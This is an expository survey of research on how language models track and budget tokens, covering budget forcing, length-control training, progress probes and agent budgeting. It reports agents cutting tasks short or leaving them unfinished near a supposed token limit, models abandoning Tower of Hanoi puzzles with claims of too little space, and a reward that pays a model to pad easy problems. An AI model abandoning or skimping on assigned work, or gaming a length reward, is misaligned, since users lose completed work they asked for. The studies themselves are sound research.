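Much of this reasoning text is unnecessary. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models used 5 to 20 times more computation than they needed on simple tasks, mostly to recheck their work and explore alternatives, with no gain in accuracy. But if the limit is too tight, the model runs out of tokens before it answers. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B finished none of its AIME answers within about 4,000 tokens, and 93% of them within about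 64,000.

### Cutting reasoning off, or adding "Wait"

Budget forcing can shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. To shorten it, software counts the tokens and inserts the end-of-reasoning marker at the limit, so the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, software blocks that marker and adds "Wait". The software does all the counting, as software also did for the headline network of Kikuchi and colleagues, so the resulting length isn't evidence that the model tracks anything.

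Muennighoff and colleagues built their model, s1, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning text from a Google model. Adding "Wait" raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. The choice of word mattered little. When the software blocked the marker twice, the model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", and it scored the same with either word on the other two tests. The gains levelled off after six blocks, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

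*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in s1 comes from cutting the model off early. This lowers its accuracy, so a graph of accuracy against length slopes upwards even if the model never does better than it would unaided. Adding "Wait" had an inconsistent effect, with accuracy rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth.

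Muennighoff and colleagues also tried telling s1 its limit. When the prompt gave a maximum number of tokens, the model stayed within it in only two of five settings, even after training for this. They concluded that the model can't reliably count tokens. They then stated the limit as a number of steps of about 100 tokens each. The model wrote either a few long steps or many short ones, and the total length hardly changed.

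In another experiment, they had s1 attempt each AIME problem repeatedly until an attempt came in under a length limit. Tighter limits gave higher accuracy, the opposite of the trend with budget forcing. They explain this by saying that short attempts tend to start on the right track, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Length therefore depends partly on how well an attempt is going, so cutting a struggling attempt short doesn't put it on the right track.

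### Nudging the model towards a shorter route

A hard cut-off can interrupt the model in the middle of a calculation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, instead changed the probabilities of the tokens the model chooses from:

new probability ∝ model's probability × chance of finishing within the budget after this token

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and the model has written 1,500. It gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 as the next token and "So" a probability of 0.4. A second network estimates that the model has a 10% chance of finishing within the remaining 500 tokens if it writes "Wait", and a 60% chance if it writes "So". The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the new probabilities are 20% and 80%. (The network in *Length Value Model* likewise raises its estimate of the remaining length at "Wait".)

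The second network reads the model's hidden states and predicts a range of remaining lengths for every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues apply it only at the start of each paragraph, where the model is usually least certain how to continue. This adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

They compared the method with cutting the reasoning off, at similar average lengths. These are the results on the 2024 AIME, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets:

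| Model | Full reasoning | Cut off at a limit | Budget Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% (4,446) | 16.7% (2,015) | 33.3% (2,046) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% (7,694) | 40.0% (2,936) | 56.7% (2,873) |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% (13,660) | 43.3% (4,010) | 50.0% (3,981) |

Guidance beat the cut-off every time, although two of the three models still lost a lot of accuracy.

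The hidden states may not contain a prediction of the model's own remaining output. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B predictor on reasoning text by DeepSeek-R1, so it learned to estimate how much text DeepSeek-R1 had left to write, using Qwen3-8B's hidden states as it processed that text. Cues in the text, such as the difficulty of the problem or a nearly finished calculation, could be enough for that estimate. Either way, the second network and the software control the reasoning length here.

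### A reward for hitting the target

In March 2025, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a model to do the budgeting itself. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and added a sentence such as "Think for 1000 tokens." to each maths problem, with targets between 100 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

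With a target of 1,000 tokens, the reward works out as follows:

| Answer | Tokens written | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 1,500 | 0.85 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | −0.60 |

A correct answer scores below a wrong answer of exactly the right length only if it misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens. That almost never happens with targets of up to 4,000 tokens, so the scoring rarely favors meeting the target length over answering correctly.

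This reward also pays the model to pad an easy problem. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the number as a maximum:

reward = 0 for a wrong answer; for a correct one, 0.5 + 0.0003 × (maximum − actual length), kept between 0 and 1

With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. L1-Max sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact version and was often more accurate.

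At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions of L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing applied to the model they came from. Short targets can still lead to errors. In one problem that required the square root of 104,976 + 186,624, L1 with a target of 512 tokens added the two numbers wrongly, got 391,600 and gave 625.6 as its answer. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it got 291,600 and the correct answer, 540. The target affects what kind of work the model does as well as how much it writes. Across many outputs, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

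Aggarwal and Welleck report a length error of about 3% on maths problems, which is flattering. They average the lengths first and then compare the average with the target, so an answer of 800 tokens and one of 1,200 count as a perfect result for a target of 1,000. Their appendix also gives the root-mean-square error, in which misses can't cancel out:

| Type of question | Error of the average length | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after 500 more training steps |
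| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 3.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

A typical maths answer missed a 1,000-token target by about 180 tokens, and by about 100 after further training. That is still impressive for a model of this size, especially compared with s1, which imitated examples with stated budgets but failed to learn to follow them. The LARFT experiments on word counts showed the same contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning.

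L1 controlled the length of its output much less well on general knowledge than on maths, the only subject in its training. A model that simply counted tokens would do equally well on both. The largest errors came at the longest targets, where Aggarwal and Welleck suspect there was little useful left to write.

Other developers soon adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger reasoning model with both of L1's rewards and five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

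### A budget in the model's own voice

With L1, someone has to choose the number of tokens, and users rarely know how much reasoning a problem takes. *LAPO* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) bases the number on the model's own correct answers. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and software records the lengths of the correct answers. If these are 700, 900, 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 tokens, the median is 1,000. In the first stage of training, a correct answer earns a bonus if its length falls near the middle of this range.

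In the second stage, the training software calculates a token budget and inserts it at the start of the reasoning text, in a sentence such as "I will answer the question with 1000 tokens." A correct answer then earns a larger bonus the closer it comes to that length. *LAPO* describes the budget as "self-declared", although the model doesn't choose the number. The first-person wording is meant to make the budget part of the model's plan instead of an outside order.

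LAPO cut token use by up to 40.9% and improved accuracy by 2.3% on maths tests. After training, its models need no stated budget, and they use more tokens on harder problems.

This could result from a sensible plan for each problem, but the way training sets targets could explain it more simply. Once the model has solved a problem, the software lowers that problem's target whenever the median falls and never raises it, so training keeps pushing towards the shortest reasoning that still works. A model could respond by dropping redundant checks, which would save tokens and leave harder problems with longer solutions, without ever estimating a length. To show that the model uses the number in the budget sentence, researchers could insert different numbers for the same problem and see whether the length changes to match.

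### Reading progress from the hidden states

The methods so far act on a model's input, output or training. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) instead changed the model's hidden states. They found a direction in these states that tracks how far the model is through its reasoning, then shifted the states along it to make the model finish sooner. They call this overclocking.

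Relative position is the number of reasoning tokens so far divided by the total number the model will write. Token 300 is at 30% if the model will write 1,000 tokens, but at 50% if it will write 600. Measuring relative position accurately therefore requires some information about text the model hasn't written yet. A probe could make a rough estimate without that information by combining the token's position with the usual length of a reasoning text. If the usual length is 5,000 tokens, then 50% is a decent guess at token 2,500 whatever the model is doing.

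In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tested how accurately a model's progress through its reasoning can be read from its hidden states. They divided reasoning texts for about 25,000 maths questions into ten equal parts each and trained linear probes to identify which part a single hidden state came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe on Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time and missed by about one part on average. On texts longer than 16,000 tokens, which they had kept out of the training data, its accuracy dropped to 21.2%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped from about 30% to 13%.

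That drop would be expected if the probes relied on position and usual length, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their probes may partly do so. They ran a better check on models they had fine-tuned to write a progress percentage after each segment of their reasoning. In some runs, they hid up to half of the earlier percentages during training so that the model couldn't just continue the series. The best model's reports on maths problems were off by 16 percentage points on average, while reporting 50% every time would be off by about 25. The model also beat formulas that divide the current length by the typical length, so it must have learned something about progress beyond its position in the text.

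The accuracy of any such estimate is also limited. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had a model continue the same partial reasoning several times, the continuations differed in length, so the same point could be 40% of the way through one version and 60% through another.

Changing such a signal can change the length of the reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models towards or away from the hidden states typical of the end of reasoning. At moderate strengths, the reasoning became steadily shorter or longer, and at strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by only about 1%. Above 0.8, the model began to repeat steps without making progress, much as s1 did after too many "Waits". The direction clearly affects when the model stops, but it could be a general push towards finishing, like the brevity direction of Stolfo and colleagues, rather than a measure of progress that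 the model uses.

DyCon, the method of Tu and colleagues, uses the internal signal without altering it. They fitted a linear predictor of the remaining reasoning length on 600 maths problems and applied it at every paragraph break. When it estimates that little reasoning remains, software lowers the scores of words that tend to start another round of checking. This table compares it, for the DeepSeek model from the start of this section, with a method that suppresses such words throughout:

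| Method | Score on the 2024 AIME | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% | 13,008 |
| Suppress checking words throughout | 40.0% | 7,281 |
| DyCon | 53.3% | 10,906 |

DyCon saved fewer tokens but did not lose accuracy. Tu and colleagues interpret the predictor's output as the difficulty of the remaining reasoning, which they measure by its length. Difficulty and length are hard to separate, because a model that is stuck also tends to have a lot left to write.

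### Asked for 256 tokens

Most people who want a shorter answer just ask for one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested how well this works for two Qwen models on school maths problems. The prompt asked each model to keep its reasoning under a given number of tokens:

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
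| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

With a prompted budget of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B went over the limit on 82.5% of problems. Verma concludes that each model moves towards a length determined by the problem, and that a prompted budget doesn't control reasoning length in either direction.

A model that uses 735 tokens when asked to stay under 1,024 has followed the instruction, and padding the text would have been worse. The request also had some effect, since Qwen3-8B wrote 70% more at the loosest limit than at the tightest. But the loosest limit was four times the tightest, so the difference should have been larger if the model were using the number to set its length.

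Zavidnyi and colleagues found an even weaker response on AIME problems, where there is far more text to save. They inserted a sentence stating a token budget at the start of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning while leaving the real limit at 64,000 tokens. The model averaged 27,300 tokens without the sentence and 23,400 with it, whether the stated budget was 4,000 or 16,000. The model seems to have responded to the presence of a budget but not to its size.

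### A limit that nobody stated

Models can also learn a token limit that isn't in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers usually stop each attempt at a fixed number of tokens, and an attempt that hasn't reached an answer by then gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues studied how this affects a model that is later allowed more tokens.

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems with a cap of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and tested it on AIME problems with limits of up to 64,000. With the 4,000 cap, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 percentage points at 4,000 tokens but trailed it by 30.2 points at 64,000. It hardly used the extra tokens, averaging 5,000 per answer against 27,300 for the original. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Nemotron families, showed the same reversal. The researchers call this budget internalization.

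To find the cause, they varied the training one element at a time. These are AIME scores for some of the resulting versions of Qwen3.5-4B, in per cent:

| Training | 8,000 tokens allowed | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8,000 cap | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| The same, but with an answer forced at the cap | 7.0 | 31.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
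| Imitating its own answers that ended naturally within 4,000 | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Imitating its own answers cut off at 4,000 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

In the third row, software made the model give an answer whenever it hit the cap, and that answer could still earn the reward. This removed nearly all of the accuracy loss at 64,000 tokens but also the gain at 8,000. Long reasoning apparently gets worse when it is counted as a failure in training. None of the variations tested kept both the full gain at the cap and the original model's accuracy at 64,000.

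In the last two rows, both sets of examples were correct and contained at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, but only the cut-off ones stopped the model from benefiting from more room to reason. Short examples alone are not enough to cause the problem. Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the reasoning ended naturally. The difficulty of the problems probably differed too, because a problem the model solves within 4,000 tokens is likely to be easier than one it is still working on. The cut-off examples would then have taught the model to stop early on the problems that need long reasoning.

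Losing the ability to benefit from long reasoning doesn't always lower scores much. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap used 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200 and scored 2.2 points lower. On programming problems, it used 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300 and scored one point lower.

### A budget or a habit?

Zavidnyi and colleagues say they can't tell from their measurements whether a trained model represents the cap or has just shifted towards shorter answers. The two are especially hard to distinguish because the cap never changed during training. Karpathy's line-length cell was ambiguous for a similar reason.

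A few of the results suggest that the models were following a habit. A model that kept to its cap should finish below it on any task, yet the version with the 8,000 cap averaged 8,300 tokens on programming problems, and the version with the 4,000 cap averaged 5,000 on AIME, though a few runaway answers could have raised those averages. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained a version that saw the sentence about a 4,000-token budget in every training example. It later averaged 2,500 tokens with the sentence and 5,600 without it. It treated the sentence as a signal to be brief and shortened its answers more than the budget required, which lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

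To test whether the model with the 4,000-token cap had merely learned to stop too soon, the researchers added "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens on AIME problems but got no more of them right, so they suggest that training had compressed its reasoning and not just moved the stopping point. But it still used less than a third as many tokens as the original model, so the experiment doesn't show what it could have done with 27,000.

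L1 is a better candidate for real tracking. It learned many targets at once, and its output length follows the number in the prompt, so a single habitual length can't explain its behaviour. But it could still work without keeping count, by using the number to choose a style at the start, such as "brief, no checking" for 512 tokens or "thorough, check twice" for 3,600, and writing in that style until it finishes.

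An experiment could test whether L1 tracks its token budget or only chooses a style of reasoning. Researchers could give it a target of 2,000 tokens, stop it after 800, and insert 600 tokens of harmless but useless working. L1 should then shorten the rest of its reasoning if it tracks its budget, since only 600 tokens remain, but write about 1,200 more if it has only chosen a style, since it still has the same work to do. The inserted text might also change the length simply by confusing the model, so researchers would have to insert the same text under a much larger target, where a model that tracks its budget would have no need to shorten its reasoning.

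The varied targets also make L1 a good subject for a probe. At token 800, the remaining budget is 200 tokens for a target of 1,000 and 2,800 for a target of 3,600, so a probe that reads it correctly can't be relying on position alone. The probe could still be computing the budget from the position and the number in the prompt, though, while the model itself might never combine them. Researchers could test this by changing the remaining budget inside the model, as Gurnee and colleagues did with a character count, and seeing whether the reasoning ends sooner.

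## From September 2025: agents that are told how many tokens remain

On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a feature called context awareness. Anthropic's announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, describes the feature as tracking the available tokens throughout a conversation. Developers soon noticed that, as a side effect, the model sometimes hurried to finish its work as if it were running out of tokens, even when it had plenty left.

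Space in the context window matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. Every file an agent opens and every test result it reads goes into the window, which can fill up in the middle of a job.

Software does most of the token tracking. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the server gives the size of the window, 200,000 tokens, at the start of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Xiao and colleagues inserted word counts in a similar way, but here the software also calculates how many tokens remain.

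### Wrapping up too early

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested Sonnet 4.5 for a few days before its release. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition found the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared its token limit. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of tokens left. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

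The low estimates are strange because Anthropic describes the updates as automatic, so the correct figure should have been in the text the model was reading. Their precision means little, since a language model can write "37,412" as easily as "about 40,000" whether or not it has counted anything.

Cognition stopped the shortcuts by turning on a test version of the model with a window of a million tokens but letting it use only 200,000. This is the most informative of the observations because the real limit was the same in both cases, while the model appeared to have more space. If long texts simply made the model careless, the shortcuts should have continued. However, Cognition was solving a practical problem, not running a controlled experiment, and the larger window may have changed other things about the model too.

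Anthropic ran into the same behaviour, known as "context anxiety", while building agents that write whole applications over several hours. (The name refers only to what the model does, not to any feelings.) Its engineers had two ways to free up space in the context window. In compaction, software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, software starts a new agent with an empty window and gives it notes on the work so far and the next steps.

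Compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to use resets, which took more time and tokens. Both methods free up space, but Anthropic explains that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. If so, the model may have been reacting to signs that it was far into a long task as well as to the number of tokens left.

Anthropic reports that its next large model, Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's later *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the behaviour "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". According to Anthropic's current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the token counts, so this may be because Opus 4.5 had no count to react to, rather than because it is better at judging its space. Running Sonnet 4.5 without the counts and Opus 4.5 with them would help to settle this.

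Summarising early isn't necessarily a sign of anxiety either. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) measured how full the available context was when agents first chose to compact it, with and without an instruction to wait until it was 85% full:

| Model | Tokens available | Median with the instruction | Median without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi | 128,000 | About 84% | 29% |
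| DeepSeek | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

The paper calls this context anxiety, but also notes that developers train many models to keep their context short. That can be sensible, because models tend to become less accurate as their context grows. An agent that compacts at 16% could be keeping its context short out of habit, without having misjudged its limit. One sentence in the prompt moved Kimi's median from 29% to 84%, so the model evidently had access to a good figure for its usage but wasn't using it to decide when to compact.

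### Giving up on a puzzle

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied context anxiety more systematically, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. If a model uses ten tokens per move, the 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limits of the models tested, typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens.

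Six models attempted 270 of these puzzles. A panel of language models searched the reasoning texts for statements that the task was too long for the available space. The researchers called a failure anxiety-driven if the model gave up with such a statement. Such failures made up 73.4% of all failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model that made context anxiety well known was one of the least affected, while Sonnet 3.7, which doesn't receive token counts, was the most affected. The term probably covers two different problems. In the puzzle, a model predicts that the answer will be too long to write out. In the agents that Cognition and Anthropic observed, a model rushes because its context window is filling up.

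Igbinedion and colleagues say the models gave up because they misjudged how many tokens they needed. After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models overestimated by about 24% when they had expressed anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they hadn't. But the question is ambiguous. A model that abandoned a 12-disk puzzle might estimate the length of the full solution, which is much longer than what it wrote, so even a correct estimate would count as an overestimate.

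Fine-tuning on successful reasoning texts that contained no such worries cut context anxiety by more than half, so reducing it didn't require a larger context window or new abilities.

### A countdown for the whole job

In 2026, Anthropic introduced another way to tell a model how many tokens it can use. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that a developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything an agent does in response to one user message. The server inserts a countdown, which the model reads as it works. The total covers what the model writes, including its reasoning, and the tool results it reads.

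Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

| Step | Tokens the model reads from tools | Tokens the model writes | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans, then asks for a check of the program's packages | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Reads the result, then asks for a search of the code | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| Reads the result, then writes its report | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

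The developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, but the countdown includes each piece of text only once. About a fifth of the tokens counted in this example come from text the model didn't write. The length of a tool result is unknown until it arrives, so the agent has to leave a margin of unused tokens.

The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it, for instance to complete an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting limits the length of each response, and the server enforces that limit by cutting the text off. The countdown is meant to make such cuts unnecessary by letting the model wind down in time, for example by summarising what it has found so far. Anthropic doesn't give figures for how closely models keep to their budgets.

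The countdown means the model doesn't have to count tokens itself, but it must still estimate how many the rest of the job will take. With 81,000 tokens left, an agent that needs 10,000 more has enough to double-check its work, while one that needs 200,000 should already be taking shortcuts.

### Guessing the cost in advance

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked agents to predict their own token use. The researchers tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. The agent could look through the code and run commands, but had to give its estimate before fixing anything.

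The estimates were poor. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 (1 is perfect and 0 is none), for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of how much it would write. All eight models underestimated their token use, especially input tokens, which can reach millions on one task.

Input grows so fast because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step, and the total here, unlike Anthropic's countdown, includes those repeated tokens each time. If an agent takes ten steps that each add 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step and 50,000 at the tenth, for a total of 275,000. An agent that ignored rereading would guess 50,000. This might explain some of the underestimation, but the models also underestimated how much they would write, which rereading doesn't affect.

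Some of the error is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model, and the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. In extreme cases, the difference was 30-fold. Variation like this weakens the correlation, but it doesn't explain why the estimates are nearly always too low. My best guess at the cause would be

 that agents picture a run in which everything works the first time. In the expensive runs, they kept viewing and editing the same files, and a plan made in advance is unlikely to include those repeats.

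These agents underestimated how many tokens they would need, an error that can make an agent run out. Cognition instead saw Sonnet 4.5 underestimate how many tokens it had left, which leads an agent to stop too soon.

### Asking again at every step

An agent should be able to improve its estimate as it works. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN* (June 2026) with five models and four kinds of task. They recorded each agent doing a task with no budget limit. Then they replayed the recording to the same model up to each step, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or say that the task was impossible within the budget.

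If the agent went on to use 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 is a hit and a range of 500 to 900 is a miss. This table shows the percentage of hits in runs that succeeded:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 30.3 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 23.2 | 6.5 |
| Answering questions by searching | 23.1 | 36.5 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
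| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 46.4 | 45.1 | 36.0 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Managing a warehouse | 35.9 | 17.3 | 24.7 | 50.2 | 17.3 |

Only one of the 20 results was above 50%, and no model was best throughout. Being good at a task didn't help much with giving good ranges. For example, Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges. In all 20 combinations, misses were more often too low than too high, which agrees with Bai and colleagues.

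The warehouse task has budgets for money, time and storage space instead of tokens. Lin and colleagues used it to compare the agents with a simple formula that assumes spending will continue at the same rate:

remaining cost = (cost so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − cost so far

By this formula, an agent that has spent $40,000 in 4 of 12 turns would spend another $80,000. The agents' estimates were usually more accurate than the formula's for storage space, especially early on, but often no more accurate for money. So at least some of their estimates involve more than extending a trend.

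The models were slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay is reasonable, because a run that will fail can look much like one that will succeed until quite late.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if software stopped each run the first time the model declared it impossible. This would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model seems able to tell that a task is hopeless but keeps working on it, which would be monitoring without control. This isn't quite a fair test of control, however, because the agents had no budget limit while they worked and learned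 their usage only when the researchers asked the question.

Training improved feasibility judgments much more easily than range estimates. Just from imitating examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban puzzle was still feasible. The share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to only 47% after imitation and reinforcement learning. Wider ranges would contain the true value more often, but a range that covers almost everything doesn't help with planning.

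### A forecaster outside the agent

If agents predict their own token use badly, it could be because nobody can predict it well. For comparison, *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, September 2026) presents a small statistical model that forecasts an agent's token use from records of earlier runs, without asking the agent. The data covered 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, with separate tasks for training and testing.

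TokenCast explicitly accounts for rereading. If an agent opens a 3,000-token file with 20 steps left, the file adds about 60,000 input tokens over those steps. The forecast therefore depends on how much text each part of the run adds and how many steps will follow.

These are the mean absolute errors, in tokens, for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. A "call" is one request to the model:

| When | What they predict | TokenCast | The agent itself |
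| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the task | Total for the task | 144,000 | 152,000 |
| Before a call | Total for that call | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| During a call | Total for that call | 38.9 | 80.2 |
| After a call | Rest of the task | 80,000 | 126,000 |

Before the task begins, the agent does almost as well as TokenCast. Once work is under way, TokenCast's error for the task falls by 44%, compared with 17% for the agent, even though the agent has the whole history in its context. After a call, the most helpful clues for TokenCast were the size of the last input, the number of items left in the plan and the number of calls without progress, all of which an agent could in principle use.

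The agents were also overconfident. The ranges GPT-5.4 gave before starting a task should have contained the true total 90% of the time, but they did so 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide and contained the true total 82.0% of the time.

Unlike the agents, TokenCast had practice on similar tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues tried it on an unfamiliar type of task, its errors were 31% larger than the agent's before a call and 47% larger after one. Once it had learned from 20 tasks of the new type, they were 18% and 15% smaller. Agents may therefore be limited less by poor insight into themselves than by never seeing how many tokens their earlier tasks used.

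### Six problems, one budget

An agent that knows how many tokens remain can still spend them on the wrong things. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (August 2026) gave models sets of six problems to solve on one shared token budget. Each set came from competition mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and mixed easy problems with harder ones. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set.

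In one version, the model wrote a single long answer within a token limit. In the other, it worked as an agent, and actions such as running code counted against a limit. Software showed the agent how many actions it had used and how many remained, so it didn't have to keep count.

The researchers also had each model attempt every problem alone with different budgets. From the results, they calculated the best way to divide the shared budget. This table shows the average number of problems solved by agents on the tight budget, followed by the number expected from the best division:

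| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.46 / 4.46 | 2.24 / 3.56 | 3.77 / 3.88 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.64 / 5.14 | 2.78 / 2.96 | 4.62 / 4.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.64 / 4.96 | 1.92 / 2.00 | 1.80 / 4.92 |
| Hy-3 | 1.80 / 3.38 | 1.00 / 3.00 | 1.22 / 3.14 |

Across both versions, both budgets and all six main models, the best division of tokens beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Some gap is inevitable because the best division is calculated in hindsight, using which problems the model can solve and how many tokens each one takes. With only five attempts per problem at each budget, the calculation also benefits from lucky attempts. The differences between the gaps are more informative. GPT-5.5 could see how many tokens remained in both programming and abstract reasoning. It came close to the best possible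 result in programming, but in abstract reasoning it solved three fewer problems than it could have.

Wang and colleagues examined the problems that a model missed but would have solved under the best division of the budget. On the tight budget, four of the six models missed these problems most often because they had spent the budget on other problems. This accounted for 95% of such misses for Hy-3 and 66% for GPT-5.5. On the looser budget, the most common reason for four models was that they abandoned a problem after making some progress. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they saw during a run, while the other four did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs.

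In the version with a single long answer, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets, even though the order of the problems was random. On the tight budget, the first problem took up between 20.5% and 52.9% of the text, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. This result doesn't rely on hindsight, but the models had no running count in this version, so they may have lost track of their length as well as dividing it badly.

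Wang and colleagues made three of the agents try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. All three solved more programming problems, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro going from 2.60 to 4.10 out of a possible 4.90. Results in the other two subjects were mixed, and Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that a first attempt at a programming problem is informative because the agent can run the code and see how close it is. A quick attempt at a mathematics problem uses up part of the budget without showing whether more work would help.

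## October 2025: the circuit that decides when to break a line

Many emails, scanned books and program files have lines of a fixed maximum width. A language model that continues such a text usually breaks lines in the right places, although the number that identifies a token doesn't indicate how many characters the token has. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the length of each token to the choice between a word and a line break.

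Haiku is a transformer, so it has no memory cell like the one that tracked line length in the LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues.

### Eight characters left

In one of the prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, but the prompt doesn't state this limit. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". A second prompt gives the atomic number as 50, so the next word should be "tin".

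| | "Aluminum" prompt | "Tin" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Characters the next word needs, with its space | 9 | 4 |
| Correct next token | Line break | "tin" |

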